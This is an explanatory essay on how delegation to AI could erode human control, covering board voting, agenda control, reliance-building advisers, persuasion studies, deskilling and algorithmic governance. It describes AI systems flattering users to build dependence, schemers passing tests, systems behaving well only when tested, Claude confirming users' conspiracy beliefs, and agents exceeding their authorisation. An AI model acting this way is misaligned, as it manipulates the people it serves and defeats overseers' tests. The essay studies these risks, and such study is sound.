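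Replacing the first human member with a machine removes 70 of the 126 all-human coalitions, but it gives the machine no special advantage, because any single member of a nine-person board is on the winning side 64% of the time when the others vote at random. Four machines gain their advantage by voting together, and four humans who always agreed would win just as often. But copies of the same AI model seem more likely to agree than four people with separate careers and loyalties. If several institutions relied on that model, their mistakes could coincide as well.

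Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems become deciders. Another route, human disenfranchisement, leaves fewer people in the decision. (Bales uses "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss of influence as a whole.) Suppose the board shrinks to three people because software has taken over most of its work. Everyone on it is human, but two people can now settle what once took five, and the number of minimal coalitions has fallen from 126 to 3.

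In the model, both processes end with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. Five systems that act as one are such a coalition. Whether anyone has been excluded depends on who belongs to the coalition as well as on how many minimal coalitions there are. If a board of nine people required unanimity, its only minimal coalition would be the whole board, and no member would have been excluded.

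It also matters where one draws the boundary of a decision, because a measure of who is decisive on one body, such as the board, can miss power that someone holds over that body. If shareholders can vote the five systems off at the next annual meeting, the systems control the board but not the company. If the firm that supplies the systems can change how they vote, that firm in effect holds their seats.

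People can also influence a decision without voting when it is made. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) uses social choice theory to design collective control, treating a deployed AI system as a rule that turns many people's preferences into one outcome. A program that set bus routes from passengers' rankings would decide alone each morning, but the passengers would still influence every route. Their degree of control would depend on how closely the program followed their rankings and whether they could change the rule.

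### Choosing what the board sees

Moon and Boudreaux's third route is *agenda control*, the power to determine which options the decision-makers see. Suppose people hold all nine board seats again, but the board has received twenty proposals and an AI system cuts them to three.

For simplicity, assume that the members agree on how to rank all twenty proposals and would pick the best of any list. If the system favours the proposal they would rank eighth, it can present that one with their fifteenth and nineteenth choices. The members will then choose the eighth, probably unanimously. By presenting its favourite with two worse options, the system can get the board to adopt any proposal except the two that the members like least.

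Agenda control can happen without anyone planning it. A system that ranks proposals by expected profit will drop a plan whose main benefit is safer working conditions, and the members may never know that somebody suggested it. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three routes, because the excluded options never appear.

A record of the votes would show nine people deciding by majority, exactly as before. The loss of control is visible only when one considers the original twenty proposals, because no majority can adopt a plan that none of its members has seen. Someone who counts human and machine votes is therefore more likely to miss a loss of control through agenda-setting than through any other route.

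Secretaries and civil servants have always chosen what reaches the people they serve, and a careful board can limit their power. It can ask for the full list, let any member restore a rejected proposal, or have somebody read a random sample of the rejects. These precautions take an afternoon when there are 20 proposals. With 20,000, the members would need another machine to search the rejects, and they would have to trust that machine's selection too.

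### Owning something more capable than oneself

The main objection to the fourth claim, raised by AI Impacts, is that owning far superior software doesn't disempower people. Ordinary life supports this in many ways. Accountants' clients have not lost control to spreadsheets. The head of a hospital employs surgeons whose work she couldn't do, and an airline's chief executive need not know how to fly. They stay in charge by saying what they want, looking at the results and replacing people who don't deliver. Better subordinates usually make them more powerful, because a hospital with better surgeons can achieve more of its goals. Boudreaux himself told RAND that his agency seems to have grown with AI in some ways, since he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make.

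If this is right, a machine's greater skill is not a threat in itself, and a wider gap in skill only makes the machine more useful to its owner. Four cases test how far this reasoning extends.

The owner of a chess engine can't match it and often can't explain its moves, but she isn't subordinate to it. The rules fix the goal, the result is clear within hours, and the engine acts only on the board. Winning a game gives it nothing it could use elsewhere. If she closes the program, she loses nothing except some games. But these features come from chess, and a system that ran a company would have none of them.

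The power to switch a system off is most useful to people who can manage without it. Pilots using an autopilot choose the destination, let the autopilot hold the course, and can switch it off. Somebody must then fly the aircraft immediately, so the pilots' control depends on practised skill, instruments that show what the aircraft is doing, and enough time to react. A passenger with the same switch could turn the autopilot off but could not fly the aircraft.

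A fund manager knows more about investments than the client does and may also have different interests. Economists call this the *principal-agent problem*, in which the person who delegates (the principal) can't be sure that the person acting for them (the agent) is serving them rather than himself. The client can leave at any time but may not know when to. Suppose a manager falls short of a cheap index fund by 2 percentage points a year on average, while luck moves the difference up or down by about 6 points in a typical year. The average over *n* years has a standard error of 6/√*n* points, so it would take (2 × 6 / 2)² = 36 years for the shortfall to be twice its standard error, a common test for ruling out luck.

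Clients who can't judge an investment manager's skill have other protections. An auditor can confirm that the money exists, a separate bank can hold it, and an index fund gives them a benchmark for the manager's returns and another place to invest. Courts can punish a manager who steals. Clients' control depends largely on these people and institutions, and it would be much weaker if the manager also ran the bank and chose the auditor.

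In Ajeya Cotra's analogy, which *High level hopes for AI alignment* repeats, an eight-year-old heir has to choose a manager for the company using only a test or interview of the child's own design, with no references to check. Some applicants are saints, who want to help. Others are sycophants, who will do whatever wins the child's approval, or schemers, who behave well during the interview because they want the company for themselves. A clever schemer may pass the test more easily than a saint. The child remains the legal owner and may have the right to dismiss the manager, but everything the child knows about the company comes from the manager, and the money may be gone before the child is old enough to see the mistake.

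The child heir meets only one of the four requirements for control, and perhaps not for long. The child can set goals, but can't observe whether the manager is pursuing them, can't respond if the manager isn't, and has no reliable way to choose a manager who shares them.

The hospital director differs from the heir mainly in the conditions under which she delegates. She may know as little about heart surgery as the child knows about business, but she can consult other surgeons, look at how many patients survive, and rely on a profession that disciplines its members. Surgeons also work at a speed she can follow, and none of them runs the whole hospital. The objection is sound wherever conditions like these hold, and its examples come from a world where people have spent centuries building them.

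Developers have some advantages that the child in Cotra's analogy lacks. They can test an AI system many thousands of times, examine earlier and weaker versions, and change its training if they find a problem. They can also use several systems to check one another, though this helps less if the systems have learned the same mistakes. And a system that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only for the test, as a schemer would.

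### What it takes to take a decision back

In each of these cases, control depends on whether the person could take the decision back. *Revocable delegation* is delegation that the people who delegated have the skill, information and authority to reverse in practice. The pilot has all three. The passenger with the switch lacks the skill, the client of a bad fund manager lacks the information, and the four people outvoted by five machines lack the authority.

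*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes what a responsible transfer of this kind would involve. It defines delegation more strictly than most people would, so that handing over a task also means handing over authority and settling who answers for the outcome. How much freedom the agent should have depends on the task, and two features of the task matter especially here.

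Whether delegation gives up control depends partly on how easily someone can verify the result. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, so it hardly matters whether one trusts the system that wrote it. Open-ended research is much harder to check, so anyone who delegates it needs either a very trustworthy agent or extensive supervision. Control also depends on whether the effects are reversible. A person can throw away a draft email but can't take back a sent one, reverse a financial trade or restore a deleted database. Tomašev and colleagues recommend tighter limits on authority where mistakes are permanent.

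Being able to undo a decision is different from being able to stop delegating it. A bank can stop using a trading program today and still be bound by yesterday's trades. A manager who lets a system draft every letter can discard any draft, but after ten years may no longer be able to write a good letter. Precautions against irreversible actions do little to prevent this loss of skill, because no single draft does any harm.

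Managers can effectively supervise only a limited number of workers, known as their *span of control*. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or error. In Christiano's imagined economy, with over a thousand machine workers for each manager, other machines would have to do most of the supervision. Agents may also delegate to other agents. An owner who wants to withdraw a task then has to know which agent is now doing it, as well as which one she first gave it to.

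In aviation, a copilot may notice a mistake and say nothing when the captain has much more experience and authority. Researchers call this difference an *authority gradient*. Tomašev and colleagues worry that an AI agent might be too compliant to question a person's bad instruction. The gradient could also run the other way, with a person who is formally in charge hesitating to question a machine that has been right for years. That person would still have the legal power to overrule the machine but would not be inclined to use it.

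RAND's advice addresses the loss of skill more directly. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could return decisions to people. To pass, an organisation would need to keep the relevant experts, knowledge of how the institution works, and a way for those experts to deliberate.

A bank could run a simple test of this kind by switching off its lending program for a day each year. Suppose the bank once employed 200 loan officers, who each decided 25 applications a day, or 5,000 in total. It has since given the work to the program and kept ten officers. Without the program, they can handle 250 applications a day, or 5% of the total. The bank has full authority to take lending back, and its remaining officers know how to do the work, but it won't have the capacity until it has hired and trained more people. The test would show the managers how large the shortfall was.

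Keeping a reserve costs money. If officers still decided 5% of applications at the earlier price of £40 each, they would add £2 to the average cost of an application, while the program costs 4p. A rival without a reserve would save that £2 and could offer cheaper loans. The competition that encourages firms to delegate therefore also encourages them to give up the means of reversing that delegation, unless customers or a regulator make reserves worthwhile.

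Public knowledge may suffer from a similar problem. An article from MIT describes an economic model in which people learn less for themselves as AI agents give them better information. Common knowledge then shrinks, because it is built from what individuals learn. In the model, moderately accurate AI can still make people better off, but with very accurate AI the loss outweighs the gain, and common knowledge can reach a tipping point where it is too low to sustain itself. These results come from the model's assumptions rather than from observation, but they suggest that a community could lose the skills it needs to take decisions back even if every member was sensible to rely on the machine.

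Moon and Boudreaux also propose minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. How well such a rule protected human control would depend heavily on its wording. Suppose AI systems held five of the nine board seats and the law required every winning majority to include at least one person. The systems would need only one of the four people to agree, and if those people voted at random, at least one would do so 15 times out of 16. Requiring most of the four people to agree would protect human control much better, though it would also let two people block a good decision.

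Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision each system can make. The override rate is the hardest to interpret, because it will fall if reviewers stop paying attention but also if the machine makes fewer mistakes. Someone would have to plant known errors among the recommendations to find out which had happened. The other two are clearer. If officials once had a week to consider a decision and now have ten minutes, they have less chance to change it, however good the recommendation is.

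### Temporary and permanent loss

A complete loss of control can be harmless if it is temporary. A patient under anaesthetic controls nothing for a few hours, but he agreed to the operation beforehand, someone is watching over him, and he regains control on waking without having to do anything. A temporary loss of control can also be terrible, as when a foreign army occupies a country for five years.

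Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use the term *permanent disempowerment* only when humanity has lost both its influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. People might still be alive and prosperous. The process could begin when people transfer important decisions to AI, continue as they lose the ability to influence events, and end when they can no longer recover that ability. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step needs its own evidence, and that delegation alone doesn't show that the later steps will follow. People who have delegated a great deal may still have the right to decide, alternatives to the system they use, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

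Boudreaux gives three reasons why a loss of control might become irreversible. AI systems that held power would have to agree to give it back. People might have become so dependent on them that they no longer had the skills to take over. And removing systems from every institution that used them would be expensive and complicated.

Only the first of these looks inherently permanent. Skills can return if people have records to learn from and time to practise, and a rich society could pay a very large bill over several decades. Lack of skill and high cost would slow the recovery, but they would make it impossible only if something also prevented people from carrying it out, such as resistance from the AI systems or their operators, or a loss of knowledge so complete that nobody could begin.

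Delegation could therefore take most decisions away from humans for a long time without permanently ending human control. That would still be a serious loss to those who lived through it, and the slow recovery would also be risky. A bank that finds it can't lend without its program may need a year to train new loan officers, and it has to keep using the program until they are ready. A country in the same position with its courts, tax office and electricity grid would have to rely on the machines to run all three while it trained their human replacements.

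## How an adviser comes to decide

A bank that hands its lending decisions to a program knows it has done so, even if it later finds the step hard to reverse. The argument's third claim is that AI systems will also come to make decisions that nobody gave them, because their skill at deciding lets them manipulate situations. AI agents did sometimes act beyond their authorisation in 2026. But a system can also take over decisions just by giving advice that people gradually stop questioning. For example, a loan officer may at first read a program's recommendations and make up her own mind. If she comes to approve whatever it recommends, the program is making the decisions, even though her job description hasn't changed.

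### How reliance grows

Some researchers have proposed making powerful AI safe by building it as an oracle, a system that can only answer questions. An oracle can affect the world only when somebody acts on its answers, and that person is always free to ignore them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models what happens to this freedom over a long relationship. In its example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later he follows the route turn by turn and couldn't work out the way alone. He still wants to go to the same places, but he has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

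The model tracks *reliance*, the share of a person's behaviour that follows a system's advice. At a reliance of 0.10, the person does what the adviser says 10% of the time and what they would have done anyway the other 90%. If *e* is reliance now, reliance in the next round is

*e′* = (1 − *d*)*e* + *n*(1 − *e*).

Here *d* is how fast reliance fades, and *n* is how strongly the advice builds it. The *n* term is multiplied by 1 − *e* because advice can only change behaviour that doesn't already follow it.

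Suppose reliance, *e*, starts at 0.10, with *n* = 0.20 and *d* = 0.05. After one round it is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.275, and after two it is about 0.406. It levels off at *n*/(*n* + *d*), or 0.80, where the gain each round, *n*(1 − *e*), equals the loss, *de*. At that level, the adviser determines four out of five of the person's choices.

With these figures, reliance reaches 0.76 after ten rounds. If the adviser then stopped building it, reliance would take about 40 rounds to fall back to 0.10, because only 5% of it fades each round.

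### When building reliance pays

Whether an adviser gains from getting users to rely on it depends on what it is rewarded for. Oberman considers an adviser rewarded for the user's approval, such as a rating after each answer. He assumes that people who already rely on an adviser question it less and rate the same answer more highly.

In each round, the adviser can give its most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that builds the user's reliance on it, perhaps through flattery. The second kind of answer lowers the adviser's approval by *c* in that round, but each unit of reliance adds *b* to its approval in every later round. Let *g* be the weight the adviser gives to the next round's approval relative to this round's, so that *g* is close to 1 if it values the two almost equally.

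If reliance starts at zero and doesn't fade, one answer that builds dependence raises approval by *bn* in every later round. The total value of that gain is *bn* × *g*/(1 − *g*), which exceeds the cost when *g* is greater than *c*/(*bn* + *c*). If reliance does fade, the condition becomes

*g* > *c* / (*bn* + *c*(1 − *d*)).

Oberman proves that an adviser at or below this level of patience does best by always giving the helpful answer. A more patient adviser does better by building reliance, at least at first. When reliance doesn't fade, its best plan is to build reliance from the start and stop once the gain from a further increase would no longer make up for the loss. The more patient the adviser, the higher it raises reliance before stopping.

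In Oberman's main example, *c* is 0.1, *b* is 1, *n* is 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade, so the threshold is about 0.909. An adviser with a *g* of 0.95 would spend 64 rounds building reliance to about 47%. With a *g* of 0.99, it would build reliance to about 90%.

If the relationship ends after a fixed number of rounds and the next session begins with no reliance, the best policy depends on the length of the session. In a session of 15 rounds, an answer that builds dependence in the first round raises approval in the other 14. At a *g* of 0.95, those gains are worth about 0.097, just less than the loss of 0.1, so the best policy is never to build reliance. In a session of 16 rounds, the gains are worth about 0.102, so the best policy is to build reliance in the first round. The threshold of 16 depends on the chosen figures, but a developer who tested an assistant only in short sessions could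 find no sign of manipulation in a system that would build dependence over longer ones.

The adviser in this example doesn't decide better than the person. Without advice, the person makes the right choice every time, and the advice points to an easier but worse one. Oberman concludes that "the dangerous capability is not intelligence; it is persistence." If he is right, the third claim doesn't depend on the first, since an adviser of ordinary ability could come to make people's decisions.

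However, the theorem describes the best policy for earning a particular reward, and a real assistant may not have learned that policy. A system trained on ratings of single conversations might never learn to give up approval today for more approval next month.

### Which safeguards limit the loss

Oberman measures a person's power by what they could still secure if the adviser gave the worst possible advice. In the simplest version of the model, this is 1 − *e* of the value they could secure alone, where *e* is their reliance on the adviser. At a reliance of 0.80, the person could count on only a fifth of that value, even if the adviser in fact recommended what they would have done anyway and so caused no loss.

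It would not help to check before release that no single message can change a person's behaviour by more than their current reliance allows. Reliance is defined as the share of behaviour that messages can direct, so every message passes, even as reliance rises from 0 to 0.80. Asking users to approve the advice doesn't help either, because the adviser gains their approval by making them dependent.

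A cap on reliance works better if someone outside the relationship enforces it. If a hospital could hold its doctors' reliance on a diagnostic program to 0.20, then in the simplest version of the model the doctors would keep at least 80% of what they could secure alone. But the program could still gain by building reliance up to the cap, and a cap can't undo what has already happened. An owner who has a 5% chance each month of following advice to sell the family farm has only about an 8% chance of still owning it after 50 months.

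Ending each session early enough removes the incentive to build reliance, as in the 15-round example, but it doesn't limit how much influence an adviser can gain within a session. With *n* = 0.20 and no fading, reliance could rise from zero to about 96% in 15 rounds. A reset in the model also returns the person's reliance to its starting level, but erasing an assistant's memory may not do that, because the user still remembers the assistant. Both safeguards can also make an assistant less useful, since a cap limits good advice as well as bad, and an assistant that forgets its users can't help them as well.

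The model leaves out several things that could make the danger greater or smaller, including changes in what people want and the loss of skills they no longer practise. It also assumes that people either follow the advice or do what they had planned. A driver told to turn left might instead infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Because *n* can't be negative, a bad mistake by the adviser can't make reliance fall faster than it normally fades. Real users may abandon an adviser after seeing it fail, as people in the experiments on algorithm aversion tended to do.

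### What people ask a chatbot to decide

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether users approve of advice that could undermine their judgment. The study analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had helped write the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

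Researchers looked for three ways a conversation with an AI assistant could disempower someone. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort her view of reality by leading her to believe that the forest is worthless scrub. It might distort her value judgment by pressuring her to put the economy above nature when she doesn't really hold that value. Or it might distort her action by drafting a public comment for her that doesn't express her position.

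Severe potential for each kind of distortion appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The most common was severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality, at 0.076%, or about one in 1,300. In some of these conversations, Claude emphatically confirmed users' beliefs that they were the targets of a conspiracy. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for this kind of distortion.

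Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. Some users asked for the exact words to send a romantic partner and how many hours to wait before sending them, then came back for the next message.

These users mostly asked Claude to decide. In the conversations with potential for distorting value judgments, nearly all of them asked for a verdict, such as whether they were in the wrong. This only partly fits the third claim. Nobody formally gave Claude authority over these people's relationships, but Claude didn't take it by stealth either. The users handed over one small decision at a time, perhaps without considering the total.

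Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This is consistent with Oberman's assumption but doesn't confirm it, because the study didn't test whether relying on Claude made people rate the same answer more highly. It is also unclear whether the ratings created an incentive for disempowering responses in training. When the researchers used a model of human preferences to select among Claude's responses to 360 artificial prompts, disempowering responses didn't become much more or less common.

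Potential for disempowerment also differs from harm. A doctor knows more than a patient and controls access to medicine, so every consultation has some potential to disempower the patient, but a good doctor uses that position to help. A transcript seldom shows what a user values or does afterwards, but Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back to say "it wasn't me". Interactions with signs of such regretted actions got fewer thumbs up than average, but those with signs that users had adopted false beliefs got more, perhaps because the users didn't know the beliefs were false.

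Actual harm may be more common than these figures suggest, since people who regret taking advice don't always go back and say so. The figures are also imprecise. Claude did the classifying, and the main check was that over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. The share of rated interactions with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, which could reflect changes in the models, in who uses them, or in who leaves a rating.

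### Persuasion

The users in that study mostly wanted Claude's opinion. An adviser could also change the minds of people who disagree with it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people.

In the first, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against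 the AI and see what it would have said in their place, AI still moved opinion about four points more than they did.

The AI's lead disappeared when it had to write messages of human length at human speed. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false. The AI therefore seems to have won more by writing more than by having better judgment, so its persuasiveness is poor evidence that people should follow its advice.

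The advantage extended to a decision about money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

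A fading effect matters less if the decision comes straight after the conversation. On the board from the previous section, where four machines vote together, persuading one human member on the morning of a vote would be enough. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Board members would probably be harder to persuade than paid survey participants talking to a stranger, and they could also hear from an AI on the other side. The AI in these experiments was following instructions to persuade, so the results show that AI systems could use persuasion to gain control of decisions nobody gave them, but not that they do so.

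### Skills that fade without practice

Advice can also come to determine decisions without persuasion if people lose the ability to decide on their own. Oberman notes that neither a cap on reliance nor a reset would prevent this.

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot adenomas. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, in examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after it. The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

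The fall could have other causes. The study didn't assign examinations at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. According to Margondai and colleagues, critics have pointed out that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection. The study didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though one might expect both to fall if the doctors had lost skill.

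Evidence from other professions is weaker. In interviews and discussions reported in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), professionals described becoming less sharp at planning and checking work by hand. One physicist said, "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." This loss of confidence could increase reliance on AI even if the physicist's own judgment were as good as ever. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that the use of AI for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2% over three survey rounds. It interprets this rise as part of a pattern of declining skill, but people can use a tool more often without getting worse at the task.

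People who are still learning may be at greater risk, because they may never acquire the skill. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. They also didn't finish significantly faster. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) uses another experiment to argue that the effect depends on how people use AI rather than on whether they have it. It also cites earlier work in which assistants that held back the answer, for example by asking questions instead, prevented the loss but didn't make people better than they would have been without AI.

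Margondai and colleagues conclude that a person working with AI is often more capable, and that the same person may be less capable without it. They are much less certain of the second point, because the field evidence for it is one disputed study, a parallel with aviation, and some small or correlational findings. Evidence from earlier technologies mostly counts against it.

People can lose a skill without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. They can still choose where to go, and they get there more easily. A doctor who can no longer tell when a program has missed a tumour is worse off, because she needs that skill to decide whether to trust the program.

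### When deference is rational

People defer to doctors, lawyers and engineers every day, and usually they are right to. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025) asks when they should do the same with AI. He begins with the track-record argument: if an adviser is reliably right more often than you are, you will be right most often if you adopt its view. Mixing in your own judgment tends to make the result worse, for the same reason that unselective overrides do. If a loan officer overruled a more accurate program because she wanted to decide for herself, and wrongly refused someone a loan, the applicant could reasonably complain.

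On the strictest version of this view, the program's verdict should replace the officer's own reasons entirely. Lange rejects this. Even a very reliable program may lack a fact the officer knows, and its success may lead her to assume that it has already taken the fact into account. If the program gives no reasons, she will also have given up her own without getting any in return.

He proposes that people defer to a reliable AI by default, but withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations. The loan officer should do so if the program was tested only on household loans and the application is for a farm, or if an audit shows that the program keeps making the same kind of mistake. She should also do so if an equally reliable person or program disagrees with it, or if she has evidence it probably didn't consider, such as news that the applicant's employer closed this morning.

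This default applies only to systems with demonstrated reliability. Lange requires sustained accuracy in the relevant domain, a way to keep checking it, and a way for users to notice when one of the exceptions applies. Users don't necessarily need to understand how the system reaches its answers. He thought in 2025 that few systems met these standards, though some specialised medical imaging programs came close after rigorous clinical testing. AI forecasters have since built a public record on one kind of question. No similar record exists for a chatbot's advice on whether to leave a husband, and Sharma and colleagues found that personal relationships had the greatest potential for disempowerment.

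Lange expects his approach to help preserve expertise because people must stay alert to exceptions. The experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that people will. An institution can do part of this work by auditing the program for recurring errors and comparing its answers with another system's. But recognising an unusual case, or a fact the program has missed, often depends on the user, whose skill may be fading. Lange suggests that a user with new evidence could give it to the AI and ask for an updated assessment. That is sensible if the AI has a good record of revising its answers correctly. Without such a record, a long and persuasive reply is little evidence that the new assessment is right, since inaccurate claims persuaded participants in the persuasion experiments about as much as accurate ones did.

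Rational deference therefore depends on accuracy, but Oberman's equation does not include it. One loan officer may have a reliance of 0.80 because she has seen a program's audited results, and another because the program always agrees with her first and then flatters her. They will behave much the same until the program gets worse. The officer who follows the audits will then have a reason to stop relying on it, if someone still carries out the audits and reports them honestly.

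## Being subject to someone else's automated decisions

A loan officer who stops trusting a program can review a case herself, but the applicant has to accept the program's decision, however the bank came to rely on it. As institutions delegate more decisions to machines, most people will encounter these systems mainly in the applicant's position, as claimants, patients or employees. Whether this makes them subordinate depends on what it means to be unfree.

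### Interference and domination

Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* gave an account on which people are unfree to the extent that others interfere with what they could otherwise do. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued instead in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, whether or not that ever happens. He calls this *domination*. A slave whose kindly master never interferes is still dominated, because he can do as he likes only while the master allows it. Bales used the word for illegitimate power in general, while Pettit's test is whether the people under a power can control it. A tax interferes with everyone who pays it, but it doesn't dominate citizens who can challenge it in court and vote out the government that imposed it.

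Suppose a benefits office replaces its caseworkers with a decision system. Of every 10,000 people the caseworkers turned away, 1,200 were entitled to the money, compared with 200 of every 10,000 the system turns away. But the system gives no reasons, nobody can appeal, and the agency that runs it isn't accountable to voters.

On the first account, this is an improvement, because an accurate system should make fewer wrongful demands for repayment, which are clearly interference. It should also wrongly refuse fewer benefits, though one could object that refusing a benefit withholds help rather than interfering. On Pettit's account, every claimant is unfree, including those the system pays correctly, because the agency could tighten the rules tomorrow and they could neither find out why their money had stopped nor do anything about it.

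Pettit's account applies to human caseworkers too. A caseworker who can lose the file of a claimant he dislikes has power over her, and it is more personal. She would be freer under a program that applied published rules, gave reasons and allowed appeals. The domination comes from the lack of reasons, appeals and political control, and an office staffed entirely by people can lack all three.

On Pettit's account, only someone with a will can dominate others, so the operator can dominate claimants but the system can't. Suppose the agency locked the system so that nobody could ever change it, and then disbanded. No one could then interfere with claimants at will, but claimants would have even less chance of changing a bad rule. Their situation would resemble living in a harsh climate. Pettit's account therefore explains subordination to an operator better than subordination to a machine.

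Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two of Pettit's critics, argue that the first account can deal with unused power by counting the probability of interference. On their view, a claimant is already less free if the agency has a 10% chance of cutting her off without cause this year, but she loses no freedom if the chance is zero. Pettit's supporters can answer that a claimant who must stay on good terms with the agency will hesitate to criticise it. The disagreement matters less in practice than in theory, because an outsider has little way of knowing that the chance is close to zero when the agency gives no reasons and allows no appeals.

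### Danaher on legitimacy and opacity

Even if the claimants are free enough, someone might doubt that the office has any right to rule on their claims. John Danaher raises this doubt about public decisions in general in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). An *algocracy* is a system of governance in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so shape how people can take part in them. A coercive public procedure needs *legitimacy* to have rightful authority over people's lives. Danaher thinks legitimacy depends partly on good results and partly on how the procedure treats people.

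Danaher adapts an argument from the political philosopher David Estlund. If decisions were legitimate only because of their results, and some people knew better than others how to achieve those results, those people should rule. Estlund rejects this conclusion because a procedure must also be justifiable to the people under it, in terms they can understand. Danaher puts algorithms in the place of the experts. He argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it limits people's ability to take part in decision procedures and to understand them, and legitimate procedures must allow both.

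Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space. Books may sit beside kitchenware, and workers can't find anything without the software's directions. They know the arrangement is meant to be efficient, but no person could follow how it works. He fears that public decision-making could start with systems that are easy to follow and become just as impossible to understand.

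Danaher argues that treating citizens as equals means letting them scrutinise the factors that lead a program to pick someone, though not every detail of the code. He thinks it is not enough for them to know the program's purpose, for example that a tax program picks out likely evaders. He sees three obstacles to this scrutiny. Companies and governments keep their programs secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers may be unable to explain, and each program interacts with many others.

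A common reply is that human officials are opaque too. A caseworker may not know why she distrusted a claimant, and she may think of her written reasons only afterwards. A program is easier to examine in one respect, because an auditor can resubmit the same claim with a different surname and see whether the answer changes. But *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* argues that the workings of algorithms are much less visible than those of bureaucracies, although they reach further into people's lives. An auditor can run such tests only if the operator allows it, and a claimant usually can't run them at all. The reply is therefore strongest for systems that outsiders can test.

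Another reply is that the state owes claimants accuracy. If the office went back to the old method so that everyone could follow its reasoning, the thousand people whom the caseworkers would wrongly refuse could fairly complain. Danaher takes this reply seriously. He cites the research since Meehl on statistical prediction and Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, though he notes that programs can reproduce that bias. He doesn't recommend dismantling these systems, because the gains may be large.

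Danaher looks for ways to keep people involved, but has doubts about each. Human review is impossible if nobody can interpret the system. If only specialists can interpret it, courts and citizens have to believe the specialists, so experts rule in place of the algorithm. Danaher also considers giving everyone an AI assistant to explain the decisions that affect them. This is more practical now than when he wrote, since a claimant can ask a chatbot to explain a refusal letter. But she then depends on whoever built the chatbot, and she may defer to it as completely as the office that refused her claim defers to its own system.

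Danaher's argument is strongest where a decision rests on patterns that nobody can state, and weaker where a program's rules are simple but secret, because a court or legislature could order the operator to publish them. In the best-documented cases of harm, the trouble came mostly from simple, secret rules.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to claim back welfare payments. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains that the system spread the income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

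Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her total of A$13,000 averages A$500 over 26 fortnights, so the system counts A$500 as unreported income in each fortnight on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the system calculates a debt of A$3,250, though she owes nothing.

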